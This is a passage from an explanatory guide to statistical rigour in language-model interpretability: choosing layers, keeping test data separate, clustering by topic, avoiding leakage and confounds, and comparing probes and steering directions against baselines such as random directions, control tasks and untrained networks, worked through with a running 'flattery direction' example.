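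Another remedy is to take the simplest candidate within one standard error of the best. A validation d of 1.9 has a standard error of 0.34, so any candidate above 1.56 would qualify. For extraction methods, "simplest" might mean a difference in means instead of a trained probe. It has no obvious meaning for layers, so the researcher should choose a default beforehand, such as layer 16, and switch only if another layer beats it by more than one standard error. Because the layers' errors are correlated, the gap between two layers has a smaller standard error than either score, so she may keep a default that is a little worse.

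Whichever rule she uses, she should publish the scores of all 32 layers, because a broad plateau supports a different claim from a single peak. If she wants confidence intervals that hold at all 32 layers at once, she can multiply each standard error by 3.16 instead of 1.96.

She should also resample the data by drawing whole topics, rebuild the directions each time, and report how often each layer scores best. Di Cicco gives such a count, from 50 splits, for the last eight layers of a 36-layer model.

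| Layer | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times chosen | 13 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Layer 30 won most often, but in fewer than a third of the splits. This instability hardly affects prediction, because the average cross-validated AUROC of the eight layers ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878. It would be a serious problem for a claim that the model represents correctness at layer 30. Even a stable winner isn't proof of a good direction, since it may be the layer that best represents some other difference between the texts, such as length.

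### Two recent designs

Two studies from November 2026 separated selection from testing in different ways. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for eight emotions, such as joy and anger, and tested whether two small Qwen models use them to judge whether a text is positive or negative. Raj steered four models towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy.

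| | Khan and colleagues | Raj |
|---|---|---|
| Building directions | 7,417 texts labelled with emotions | 204 to 900 questions per behaviour |
| Choosing the layer | 1,202 texts from two emotion datasets | 68 to 300 questions per behaviour |
| Kept for the end | 20,000 Amazon reviews | 68 to 300 questions per behaviour, and 4,172 benchmark questions |

Khan and colleagues averaged each emotion's AUROC over three neighbouring layers. They then calculated the mean and the 25th percentile across emotions, took the lower of the two datasets' values for each, and combined the results. To score well, a layer had to work on both datasets and for the harder emotions. They chose layer 14 in the smaller model and layer 18 in the larger one. They did this without sentiment labels, so they could not have favoured a layer because emotions happened to predict sentiment there.

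The researchers kept no separate data for emotion detection itself. The AUROCs at the chosen layers, 0.876 and 0.896, come from the validation texts, so the paper calls them "descriptive". For the sentiment tests, the researchers had already inspected the TweetEval data, a collection of tweets, earlier in the project, but they froze every classifier before checking its predictions on the Amazon reviews.

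Khan and colleagues trained classifiers that combined the model's own preference for "positive" or "negative" with the text's projections onto the emotion directions. On the tweets, adding the projections raised accuracy by 6.26 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.55 for the larger one. On the Amazon reviews, the same classifiers gained only 0.52 points for the smaller model and lost 0.30 for the larger. Earlier inspection of the tweets is not the only possible cause of this drop, because reviews also differ from tweets, and classifiers trained on film reviews showed no such drop. Still, only the Amazon figures come from data that could not have influenced the method.

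Raj chose layers by their effect on behaviour instead of by separation. Raj first scanned every layer at two strengths to find a promising region, then searched nine layers at nine strengths and picked the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions. Next, Raj chose the setting with the strongest effect that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, fixed that choice and tested it on new questions. Raj never chose again after a failure on the test data.

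Across 109 frozen settings, the average behavioural effect was almost the same on validation and test data, with shifts of 0.125 and 0.124 in the probability of the intended answer. The benchmark limits held much less reliably. At the 1-point limit, 23 of 24 settings still had a supported effect on behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit on new benchmark questions. At the 3-point limit, 44 of 55 settings stayed within it.

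The selection rule helps explain the difference. A stronger push usually changes behaviour more and lowers accuracy more, so choosing the setting with the largest effect within a limit tends to pick one close to that limit. Some of these settings pass on one sample of questions by luck and fail on the next. The test was also strict, since it required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit. Raj notes that uncertainty may account for some of the failures. Whatever the cause, a researcher who had reserved test data only for behaviour would have missed the problem.

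### Using the test data again

The flattery researcher may dislike her test d of 1.5, rewrite some training prompts, build a new direction and test it on the same 25 pairs. She would then be using the test pairs as a second validation set. If she tries ten equally good versions and reports the best, she can expect to overstate d by about 0.49 when their errors are independent, or by about 0.25 when the errors have a correlation of 0.75.

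Lones observes that even if every team tests only once on a shared benchmark, the community tests many times, and the top-ranked method may rank first because it happens to suit those particular examples. Several of the datasets that Raj used are standard in steering research, so earlier results on them may have influenced which methods people now consider worth trying, and splitting the data at random can't remove that influence.

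If the researcher learns something from the test pairs and wants to act on it, she can move them into the training data and write another 25 test pairs on new topics.

### Deciding in advance

Even with reserved data, a researcher can see the test results and then choose which statistic to report or what counts as success. For example, she might plan to require an AUROC of 0.90, obtain 0.86, and then lower the requirement to 0.85. Preregistration addresses this by having her record the analysis and the criteria before the results exist.

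Acharya and colleagues list their criteria and the outcomes, including failures. For instance, on the ordinary scale, the probes' advantage over the models' own answers about last letters was smaller in larger models, with a correlation of −0.81 between advantage and model size. The plan required a correlation of at least 0.4 in magnitude, with p below 0.05, on a scale that doesn't compress scores near 100%. On that scale the correlation was −0.31 (p = 0.24), so they dropped the claim.

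In a second case, an unplanned result looked convincing. In the main experiments, asking for a word's last letter before showing the word made the letter easier to read from the word's activations in all 16 models. Acharya and colleagues wrote down a prediction, then ran a follow-up that compared the question with another opening. The effect appeared in only 11 models, too few to meet their criterion. Changing the opening from "The word" to "In the word", with no question before the word, shifted accuracy by about as much. The original pattern was real, but it came from the models' sensitivity to any change in the preceding text.

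They kept the criteria in the project's analysis plan. A dated entry in a public registry would give readers more assurance, but even a private file makes it harder for researchers to misremember what they expected. For the flattery study, a short note would be enough: "We will choose the layer by validation d. We will count the result as a success if the test interval for d lies above 1.81."

### Should exploratory work be exempt?

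Some researchers will object that these rules belong in drug trials. Much interpretability research is exploratory, and nobody knows in advance which layer, token or method will be interesting. Holding back half the data makes discoveries less likely, and a plan written too early may commit researchers to a bad measure. On this view, requiring every project to confirm its findings would mostly reduce the number of projects.

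The argument justifies exploring the data freely, but not presenting what someone found that way as though it had passed a test. Researchers can explore without following these rules if they label the resulting numbers as exploratory. Acharya and colleagues found that further training after the initial training seemed to change where models keep readable information, with a p-value of 0.008. They had not planned the comparison, and the affected models all came from two families, so they reported "an observation, not a finding".

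In a larger result from Khan and colleagues, removing the emotion directions from activations reduced accuracy on the tweets by 2.39 and 1.10 points more than removing random directions, with the overall size of the change matched. All four tweet comparisons remained significant after Holm's correction for eight tests, but the researchers called the analysis exploratory because they had already inspected the examples, which Holm's method can't correct for. On film reviews they had not used before, the corresponding differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and none of the four comparisons remained significant after correction. The change of dataset may explain some of the drop, but a reader who had taken the tweet result as confirmed would have expected larger differences.

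The weakness of labelling a result "exploratory" is that people cite the number and drop the word. Khan and colleagues put the word in their abstract, next to the result, where people citing it are most likely to keep it. With contrast pairs, the researcher can often do better than a label by testing the result on new data. Neuroscientists must pay to scan more people to confirm a result, but she can write 25 new pairs in an afternoon and run them through the same model. She should do this before calling layer 17 "the flattery layer" in a title.

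### What to report with a layer

To judge a claim about a chosen layer, a reader needs to know:

- how many layers, token positions, extraction methods and prompt sets the researcher tried, including those she abandoned;
- how many examples, on how many topics, she used for building, choosing and testing;
- the rule that picked the layer, and what it does with near-ties;
- the chosen layer's validation score and its test score, with an interval for the test score;
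- the scores of all the other layers;
- how often the same layer won when she resampled the data;
- whether anyone had used the test data before, and for what;
- which decisions she made before seeing any results.

The flattery researcher could report most of this in a short paragraph (the resampling result is invented): "We built difference-in-means directions at 32 layers from 50 pairs on 10 topics, using the last token, and tried no other method. Layer 17 had the highest d, 1.9, on 25 pairs from 5 other topics. It had the highest d in 38% of resamples, and one of layers 14 to 20 did in 91%. On 25 unused pairs from 5 further topics, d was 1.5, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.9 to 2.1. We fixed the layer and the statistic before scoring these pairs."

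## Counting independent examples and keeping test data separate

The flattery researcher's interval of 0.9 to 2.1 assumes that her 25 test pairs are independent. But they cover only five topics, and pairs on the same topic tend to give similar results. If the direction responds strongly to flattery about gardening, all five gardening pairs will have large differences, so she learns much less from the fifth pair than from the first.

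The same problem arises whenever several examples share a source. Tokens from one response share its subject and tone, and attention carries information from earlier tokens into later ones. Paraphrases of one template share most of their wording. Counting such examples as independent makes the standard error, and therefore the p-value, too small, though it doesn't change d. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, calls this mistake pseudoreplication, a term from the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert.

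### What a repeated example is worth

The design effect measures how much information the repetition costs. For groups of equal size, the survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of examples in each group and ρ is the correlation between two examples from the same group. If ρ is 0, every example counts in full. If ρ is 1, each group counts as one example. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the effective sample size, and multiplying the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect corrects it.

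The researcher's full set has 100 pair differences, in 20 topics of five. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 100 differences carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. If a fixed direction has a paired d_z of 0.3, treating the pairs as independent gives t = 3.0 and p = 0.003. Correcting the standard error lowers t to 2.02, and with only 20 topics, p is about 0.06.

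Treating tokens as independent examples is even worse. If she projects all 200 tokens in each of 100 responses, she has 20,000 numbers. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5, so the 20,000 tokens are equivalent to about 199 independent ones. Suppose half the responses are flattering and the token-level d is 0.1. An ordinary t-test gives t = 7.1 and a p-value of about 10⁻¹², while the corrected t is 0.7, with a p-value of about 0.5. If the classes didn't differ at all, the ordinary test would still find a significant difference about 85% of the time.

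Adding examples to existing groups soon stops helping, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of groups divided by ρ. Making the responses five times as long would raise the effective sample size only from 199 to just under 200. With ρ = 0.3, pairs on 20 topics are equivalent to at most 67 independent pairs, however many she writes on each topic. She would do better to write one pair on each of 100 topics.

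She can estimate ρ from her own pairs:

ρ ≈ (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W)

Here W is the average variance within topics and B is m times the variance of the topic averages. With B = 2.2 and W = 0.7, ρ is 0.3. The estimate is rough, since 20 topics with five examples each would give a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 0.5.

### What matching topics leaves in place

Each flattering text has a plain partner on the same topic, so it may seem that topics can't matter. Suppose the gardening texts have average projections of 15 (flattering) and 12 (plain), and the tax texts have averages of 8 and 7. Subtracting within pairs removes the fact that gardening texts project higher overall. It leaves average differences of 3 and 1, because flattery has a larger effect on the gardening texts. In general,

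pair difference = average effect + topic's departure from it + noise

All five pairs on a topic share the middle term. The ρ in the design effect is the fraction of the differences' variance that comes from this term, so she must compute ρ from the differences, not the raw projections.

Balancing answer letters has the same limitation. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built vectors from multiple-choice questions and randomised whether A or B was the intended answer, so the letter cancelled out of the average difference. On some datasets, the vectors still moved the model much more readily towards one letter than the other. The letter and whether the intended answer was "Yes" or "No" together often explained much of the variation between examples.

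### Analysing whole groups

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the standard advice for testing language models. He treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. When questions come in groups, such as several about one reading passage, the groups are the independent draws.

The simplest remedy is to average within each group and analyse the averages, so the researcher would run a t-test on the 20 topic averages. Miller also recommends averaging repeated answers to the same question, and warns that pooling all the answers gives the wrong standard error.

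Clustered standard errors keep the individual examples but allow for correlation within groups. For pair differences with an overall mean, the formula is

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ over topics of (sum of the topic's deviations from the mean)²]

The standard error is large when the pairs on a topic all deviate in the same direction, because their deviations add up, whereas random deviations mostly cancel. In Miller's examples with Anthropic models, accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points on DROP, a reading test, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. The MGSM result implies a ρ of about 0.28 between translations of a question, so 0.3 is a plausible value for closely related prompts.

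This formula underestimates the error when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 groups. It also reports that tests at the 5% level have false-positive rates of 8% to 12% when there are 11 to 20 groups. With 20 topics of equal size, a t-test on the topic averages is safer because it accounts for the small number of topics.

A mixed model estimates the average effect and the variation between groups together, which is useful when topics have different numbers of pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's approach with a mixed model to compare several language models. The flattery researcher should adapt that model because it gives each group of questions a baseline that all the language models share, and a shared baseline cancels when she subtracts one class from the other.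 She needs a term that lets the effect of flattery vary by topic. She should also check the fitted variances, since Mandujano Reyes found that the software can estimate clustering as zero in simulated data that contain it.

She can also shuffle or resample whole groups. The permutation test described earlier uses a separate coin toss for each pair, which tests whether the labels matter on any topic. To test for an average effect across topics, she tosses one coin per topic and swaps the labels of all five pairs together. Twenty topics allow about a million arrangements, but her five test topics allow only 32. Her two-sided p-value therefore can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.06, however well the direction works.

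Her test interval has the same weakness, because the 25 test pairs cover only five topics. The design effect of 2.2 raises the standard error from 0.32 to about 0.47, and with five topics the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96. Her d of 1.5 then has an interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.8. The narrower interval would have been justified if each pair had covered a different topic.

Later work suggests that many researchers still count the wrong unit as an independent example. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. The paper itself resamples whole questions instead of paraphrases.

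The choice of what to count as an independent example can change a conclusion. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies why training a model on narrow bad examples can make it behave badly in general. In one part of the study, 5,200 generated answers came from 8 distinct prompts. In another, the researchers removed a direction from the model and tested whether misbehaviour fell by more than the ability to portray a villain. When they counted each of the 195 rows of data as independent, the interval for this difference was narrow enough to rule out an effect of the size they cared about. But the rows came from 75 prompts, and when they counted prompts instead, the interval was too wide to rule out such an effect, so they claimed only that they had not found one.

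### Which groups matter

Someone could object that the researcher chose her 20 topics deliberately, so they aren't a random sample. *GYROval* cites an argument by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues that whether to cluster depends on how researchers sampled the data and assigned the treatment, and that correlation within groups alone doesn't require it. If she wants a monitor only for conversations about these 20 topics, the differences between them are part of what she is measuring, and she needs to account only for variation within topics.

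But calling a direction "the flattery direction" makes a claim about flattery in general. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes the "fixed-effect fallacy" from psychology, in which researchers treat the stimuli they happened to use as the only ones of interest. To support a general claim, she should treat her topics as a sample, even if an imperfect one, and cluster by topic.

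Examples that come from the same language model also form a group. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that responses from one model are not independent in the way that responses from different people are. All 200 of her texts went through the same model, so even a perfect analysis would support a claim about that model only. A claim about language models in general would require testing several models.

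### How test information leaks

Leakage happens when information about the test examples affects a direction or the choice between directions. Reusing test data is one cause, but leakage can also happen when a researcher follows the three-way split.

The most damaging cause is near-duplicates on both sides of the split. In the earlier model of pure noise, with 4,096 equal dimensions and 100 training texts per class, new texts have an expected d of zero. Suppose instead that every test text has a near-duplicate in the training set with the same label, and that the activations of the two texts have a correlation of 0.9. The expected d is then 0.9 times the in-sample value of 9, or about 8. Even a correlation of 0.1 would produce a d of 0.9, although the classes don't differ.

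Paraphrases of the same template can end up in both the training and test sets if someone writes 20 templates, generates paraphrases of each and then splits the results at random. For this reason, Lones warns against augmenting data before splitting them. Splitting by topic, as the researcher did, doesn't prevent this overlap if one template spans several topics. She should also assign each template to a single set before writing any variants, and then search for test texts that closely resemble a training text.

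Preprocessing can also leak information from the test texts. If she rescales dimensions or computes principal components on all 200 texts without using the labels, she can't make a useless direction separate the test classes on average, though she may shift the score of a useful one. Steps that use the labels are much riskier. If she keeps the 100 dimensions that best separate all her flattering texts from all her plain ones, she repeats the mistake shown in the brain-scan demonstration by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, where random numbers appeared to carry information.

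Filtering test pairs can also cause leakage. Suppose she inspects 100 test pairs and drops the ten with the most negative differences because they look badly written. If the direction has no effect, the other 90 will still have an average d_z of about 0.23, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. Dropping every negative pair would raise d_z to 1.3. She can remove bad examples, but she should judge them by reading the texts without knowing their projections.

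Dependence between training and test texts is hardest to notice when a single language model writes both. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), which trains probes for four concepts, generates all its examples with the same model and prompt. It makes both texts in a pair follow a template's sentence structure, which limits how much the structure can reveal the label. Without such a step, a probe can separate the classes by the model's writing habits. If the model tends to begin flattering texts with "What a", it will do so on every topic, so testing on held-out topics won't reveal the problem.

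### A clean score for the wrong reason

The "What a" problem is one of confounding. Leakage makes the test score a wrong prediction of performance on new texts of the same kind. With a confound, the score may predict that performance accurately, but the direction represents something other than the concept. A larger test set from the same source would make the score more precise, but the score still wouldn't measure how well the direction represents the concept.

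Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that wording confounds probes that detect harmful requests. Across seven models, probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with at least 98.8% accuracy on held-out prompts from the datasets used for training. But they caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two new harmful datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench. A badly placed threshold doesn't fully explain this drop, because one probe for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in another new dataset and none of the harmful ones in HarmBench.

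Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content of prompts but keeping the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When they also paraphrased the harmless versions, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, which shows that the probes had relied heavily on the form of the request.

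In lie detection, the instruction given to the model is often the confound. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three language models answer factual questions, once as a normal assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther. Most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones well, but they could have done so by detecting the instruction, because every false answer followed an instruction to play a character. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character instruction.

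They also built tests that reversed other possible confounds. In one, the model was told to put its answer in square brackets, but only the wrong answer was bracketed. A probe that tracks obedience to instructions would rank the wrong answer as more truthful. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Separate instructions | Same character instruction | False answer more likely | False answer obeys the format |
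|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Its perfect scores on the reversed tests are unsurprising, because they designed its training data to break those links. Its score of 0.976 with the shared character instruction is more informative, because no character appeared in its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues expect other confounds to remain.

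A confound can also make steering seem to fix a model's errors. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that answered "entailment" to every logic problem, even when the correct answer was "contradiction". They built a steering vector by subtracting the model's average activation on problems it got wrong from its average on problems it got right. Success and failure matched the two answer labels almost exactly, so the vector mostly represented a preference between labels. Steering only on contradiction problems raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. But applying the same vector to problems the model already handled lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" to many of them too.

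Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the confounding goes much further. They propose that directions for correctness, safety and bias mainly track the probability the model assigns to an answer. Probes they trained on pairs of wrong answers, one more probable than the other, still tended to pick correct answers on new questions. But some of the older lie detectors ranked true answers above false ones almost perfectly even when von Klinski and colleagues had made the false answers more probable. The models and tasks differ, so the results don't directly conflict. Together they suggest that the training examples determine whether a probe relies on probability.

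### Holding out topics, templates and datasets

A researcher can test for confounds by holding out larger and larger units of data. Testing on new topics shows whether a direction depends on particular subject matter, and testing on new templates shows whether it depends on phrasing. Testing on new datasets also changes the writer, the format and the labelling method.

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that predict how well people write in a language they are learning, holding out whole collections of essays. Average agreement with human grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.587 on familiar collections and 0.379 on held-out ones. The probes' advantage over a simple baseline fell from 0.141 to 0.043. The paper attributes the drop to cues such as language and topic, but grading standards may also have differed between collections.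 Finding the cause would take a more specific test.

Good transfer isn't proof either, because two datasets can share a confound. Suppose the flattery researcher tests one direction in five ways and gets these invented results.

| Test pairs | d |
|---|---|
| Random split, same topics and templates | 2.2 |
| New topics | 1.5 |
| New topics and templates | 1.2 |
| New topics and templates, another writer | 1.1 |
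| New topics, flattering text shorter than the plain one | −0.2 |

The drop from 2.2 to 1.5 suggests that the random split was too easy. Both writers made their flattering texts longer, so the next two results could reflect length rather than flattery. When the flattering texts are shorter, the direction no longer separates the classes as intended, so it probably represents length. She can add pairs with the lengths reversed to her training set so that length cancels out of the average difference. She can then test the new direction separately on pairs where the flattering text is longer and pairs where it is shorter.

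## What a result should be compared with

The flattery researcher's direction had a d of 1.5 on test pairs she had never used, and even the wider interval that allows for topics excluded zero. This is evidence against the null hypothesis that the projections are unrelated to the labels, but not against any other explanation. A direction that represents text length could give the same d, and so might a direction from an untrained network. To test these explanations, she has to measure the score each produces.

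| Comparison | What the researcher changes | What a clearly better real score makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance guessing | Nothing. She compares her score with an AUROC of 0.5 or a d of 0 | Luck in the choice of test texts |
| Shuffled labels | She shuffles the labels and repeats the whole procedure | Overfitting, or picking the best of many candidates |
| Random directions | She replaces her direction with random ones | Any direction would do |
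| Random directions with the activations' covariance | The same, but the random directions favour dimensions that vary a lot | Any direction with a lot of variation would do |
| Control labels | She gives every word, topic or position one fixed random label | The probe memorised words, topics or positions |
| Random weights | She runs the same texts through an untrained copy of the network | The texts and the architecture are enough by themselves |

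Random directions are the easiest baseline to beat. The cosine of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, with any given direction. If flattering and plain texts differ by two standard deviations along one direction, and activations vary equally in every dimension, a random direction has a true d of about 0.03. A direction with a true d of 0.2 would beat nearly all random directions but still be useless as a monitor.

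Matching the covariance matters when a few dimensions dominate. Suppose one dimension has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 4,095 have standard deviations of 1. An ordinary random direction is nearly orthogonal to the large dimension, but a covariance-matched one typically has a cosine of about 0.84 with it. The covariance-matched direction is a fairer comparison for steering if the model responds more strongly to pushes along dimensions it uses a lot.

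### What shuffled labels can't detect

A probe trained on shuffled labels should score near chance on held-out texts. If it scores much higher, information has probably leaked from the test set. *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, used this check on probes that distinguish activations with a real image from activations without one. Probes trained on the correct labels reached at least 99% accuracy. With random labels, accuracy in three models averaged 48% to 49% and did not exceed 53% at any layer, so the 99% did not result from overfitting. But other probes distinguished real images from pure noise equally well, and this check can't show which difference between the inputs a probe relies on.

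*Learning to Read Out* (2026), which follows Pythia language models through training, shows that low scores with shuffled labels can be falsely reassuring. On three sets of number tasks, probes with shuffled labels scored below 0.56, but probes with the real labels scored 0.86 to 0.89 on an untrained model. The test pairs were new, but the individual numbers in them had also appeared in the training pairs. A probe could therefore learn a value for each number, for example that 92 is usually the larger one, without the model comparing the numbers.

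### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this kind of memorisation. They studied ELMo, an early language model, using probes that choose each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "pizza" might have tag 12 in every sentence of both the training and test data. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its tag.

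They subtracted the control accuracy from the real accuracy and called the difference selectivity. The table gives percentages.

| Probe | Activations | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

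At layer 1, the small neural network was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it could also memorise almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most common way of limiting such probes, did not reliably raise the network's selectivity. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

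Control tasks are easy to confuse with ordinary label shuffling. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs, but every occurrence of a word must get the same label. Otherwise the probe would have nothing to memorise and reuse on the test set.

Critics have questioned whether selectivity measures the right thing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task. The best way to solve the control task is pure memorisation, so the task may be a poor guide to how a probe behaves on real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although the other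 tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy, which removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

Control labels are more useful when a researcher designs them to test a specific suspicion. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the study's controls shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.263 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen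 model.

The flattery researcher can do the same for length. She sorts her texts into bands of similar length, each containing both kinds of text, and shuffles the labels only within each band. Long texts remain more likely to have the "flattering" label, so a direction that represents only length should separate the shuffled labels about as well as the real ones.

### Dead salmon in language models

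*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from the fish in the brain scanner. It defines a dead salmon as an explanation that a full analysis produces for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its example uses BERT, a 2018 language model, with all the weights replaced by random numbers. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. At every layer, they correlated the principal components with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

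The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expect that the correlations would not be significant if they had. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because a random network contains usable information about sentiment. It gives each word its own random list of numbers, and the average over a sentence keeps a trace of every word. With enough reviews, a linear probe can learn to add points for the trace of "wonderful" and subtract them for the trace of "dull". The probe has then learned about sentiment from the words, and the network has only provided a way to tell them apart.

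The paper's remedy is a test that works like the permutation test, except that each rerun randomizes the network's weights instead of shuffling the labels. The researchers tried it on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

The sentiment experiment used 1,000 sentences. Probes on the trained BERT beat random guessing at every layer, with large effect sizes. But the difference between the trained model and the random models was not statistically significant at any layer, although it grew in later layers.

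The part-of-speech experiment used 500 sentences, and accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers. Every layer again looked strong compared with a simple baseline. When the comparison was with random networks, only the middle layers' results remained significant, and the effects were much smaller.

The last task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The researchers kept the trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers the model starts with) and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, which fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the end of the network the gap was about 25 standard deviations, mainly because the random networks all scored nearly the same, so its size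 shows that the improvement is real but not that it is big.

The researchers warn that the part-of-speech result doesn't prove that the other layers lack the information. Much of that information is already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. They recommend looking at how much better the trained model does than the random ones. Similarly, failing to find a difference for sentiment with 1,000 sentences doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment, particularly when the gap was growing towards the later layers.

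Both models are also small and old. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compared three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters with random-weight versions of the same models, looking for individual activation dimensions that correspond to recognisable features. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and the random ones 0.60 to 0.68. Of 175 candidate features, 11 reached the study's threshold of 0.75 in one random model, and none did in the other two. The study used only one set of random weights per model, and its method differs from probing, so it doesn't overturn the BERT results. But it suggests that random networks don't match trained ones in every kind of analysis.

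*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses these experiments to argue for a broader position, which is that researchers should treat explanations of AI systems as statistical estimates. A paper should state what it is trying to explain, give the uncertainty, and test the finding against explicit alternatives. The position paper accepts that beating a random network is a low bar, and it exempts exploratory work. It separates four problems:

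- the estimate may be noisy;
- no explanation of the chosen type may fit well;
- several incompatible explanations may fit equally well;
- the quantity measured may not be the one in the claim.

More data and better nulls don't solve the third problem, which is the deepest according to the paper. In its example, components A and B of a tiny system both copy the input, and the output is on if either component is on. Switching off B shows that A alone reproduces the behaviour, and switching off A shows the same for B. Both results are correct and perfectly repeatable, but they suggest different mechanisms. Forcing A on while the input is off turns the output on, which rules out the explanation that only B matters.

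### Is a random network the right baseline?

One objection is that random networks are too weak a baseline. A trained model differs from a random one in many ways, and better representations of politeness, length or sentence structure could all raise the flattery researcher's d. Beating random networks would show that training helped to separate her texts, but not that flattery is what separates them. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) uses an even weaker baseline, comparing BERT's activations with random numbers of the same variance. Those numbers don't depend on the input, so beating them on held-out data shows little more than beating chance.

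Others would object that the baseline is too strong. If the concept is obvious from the words, an untrained network will do well, and a trained model may have little room to do better even if it represents the concept usefully. Hewitt and Liang's results support this. ELMo's second layer barely beat the untrained network, by 96.6% accuracy to 96.3%. But probes could memorise each word's tag much more easily from the untrained network, so Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on layer 2 must have relied more on something ELMo had learned.

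*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network trained to design molecules and an untrained copy of it. Probes on the untrained copy scored within 0.036 of those on the trained network for every chemical property, with scores of 0.581 and 0.586 for drug-likeness. Yet only the trained network could design good molecules. The study concludes that these probes can't detect what training achieved, so they are not evidence that the network learned chemistry.

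If a probe scores the same on a trained network as on a random one, its score generally seems not to be evidence of learning, though the model may still have learned the concept. This comparison is worth making whenever someone says that a model "has learned to represent" a concept. It matters much less for a monitor, because a monitor that catches flattery is useful whether or not its success depends on the network's training.

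A better comparison for a monitor is a classifier that uses only the text. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes models for information about a text's author, compares its probes with four such classifiers. Two use short sequences of characters or words, one uses 14 simple statistics such as text length and punctuation, and one uses the average of the model's input embeddings. If counting words detects flattery as well as the layer-17 direction does, there is little reason to read the model's activations.

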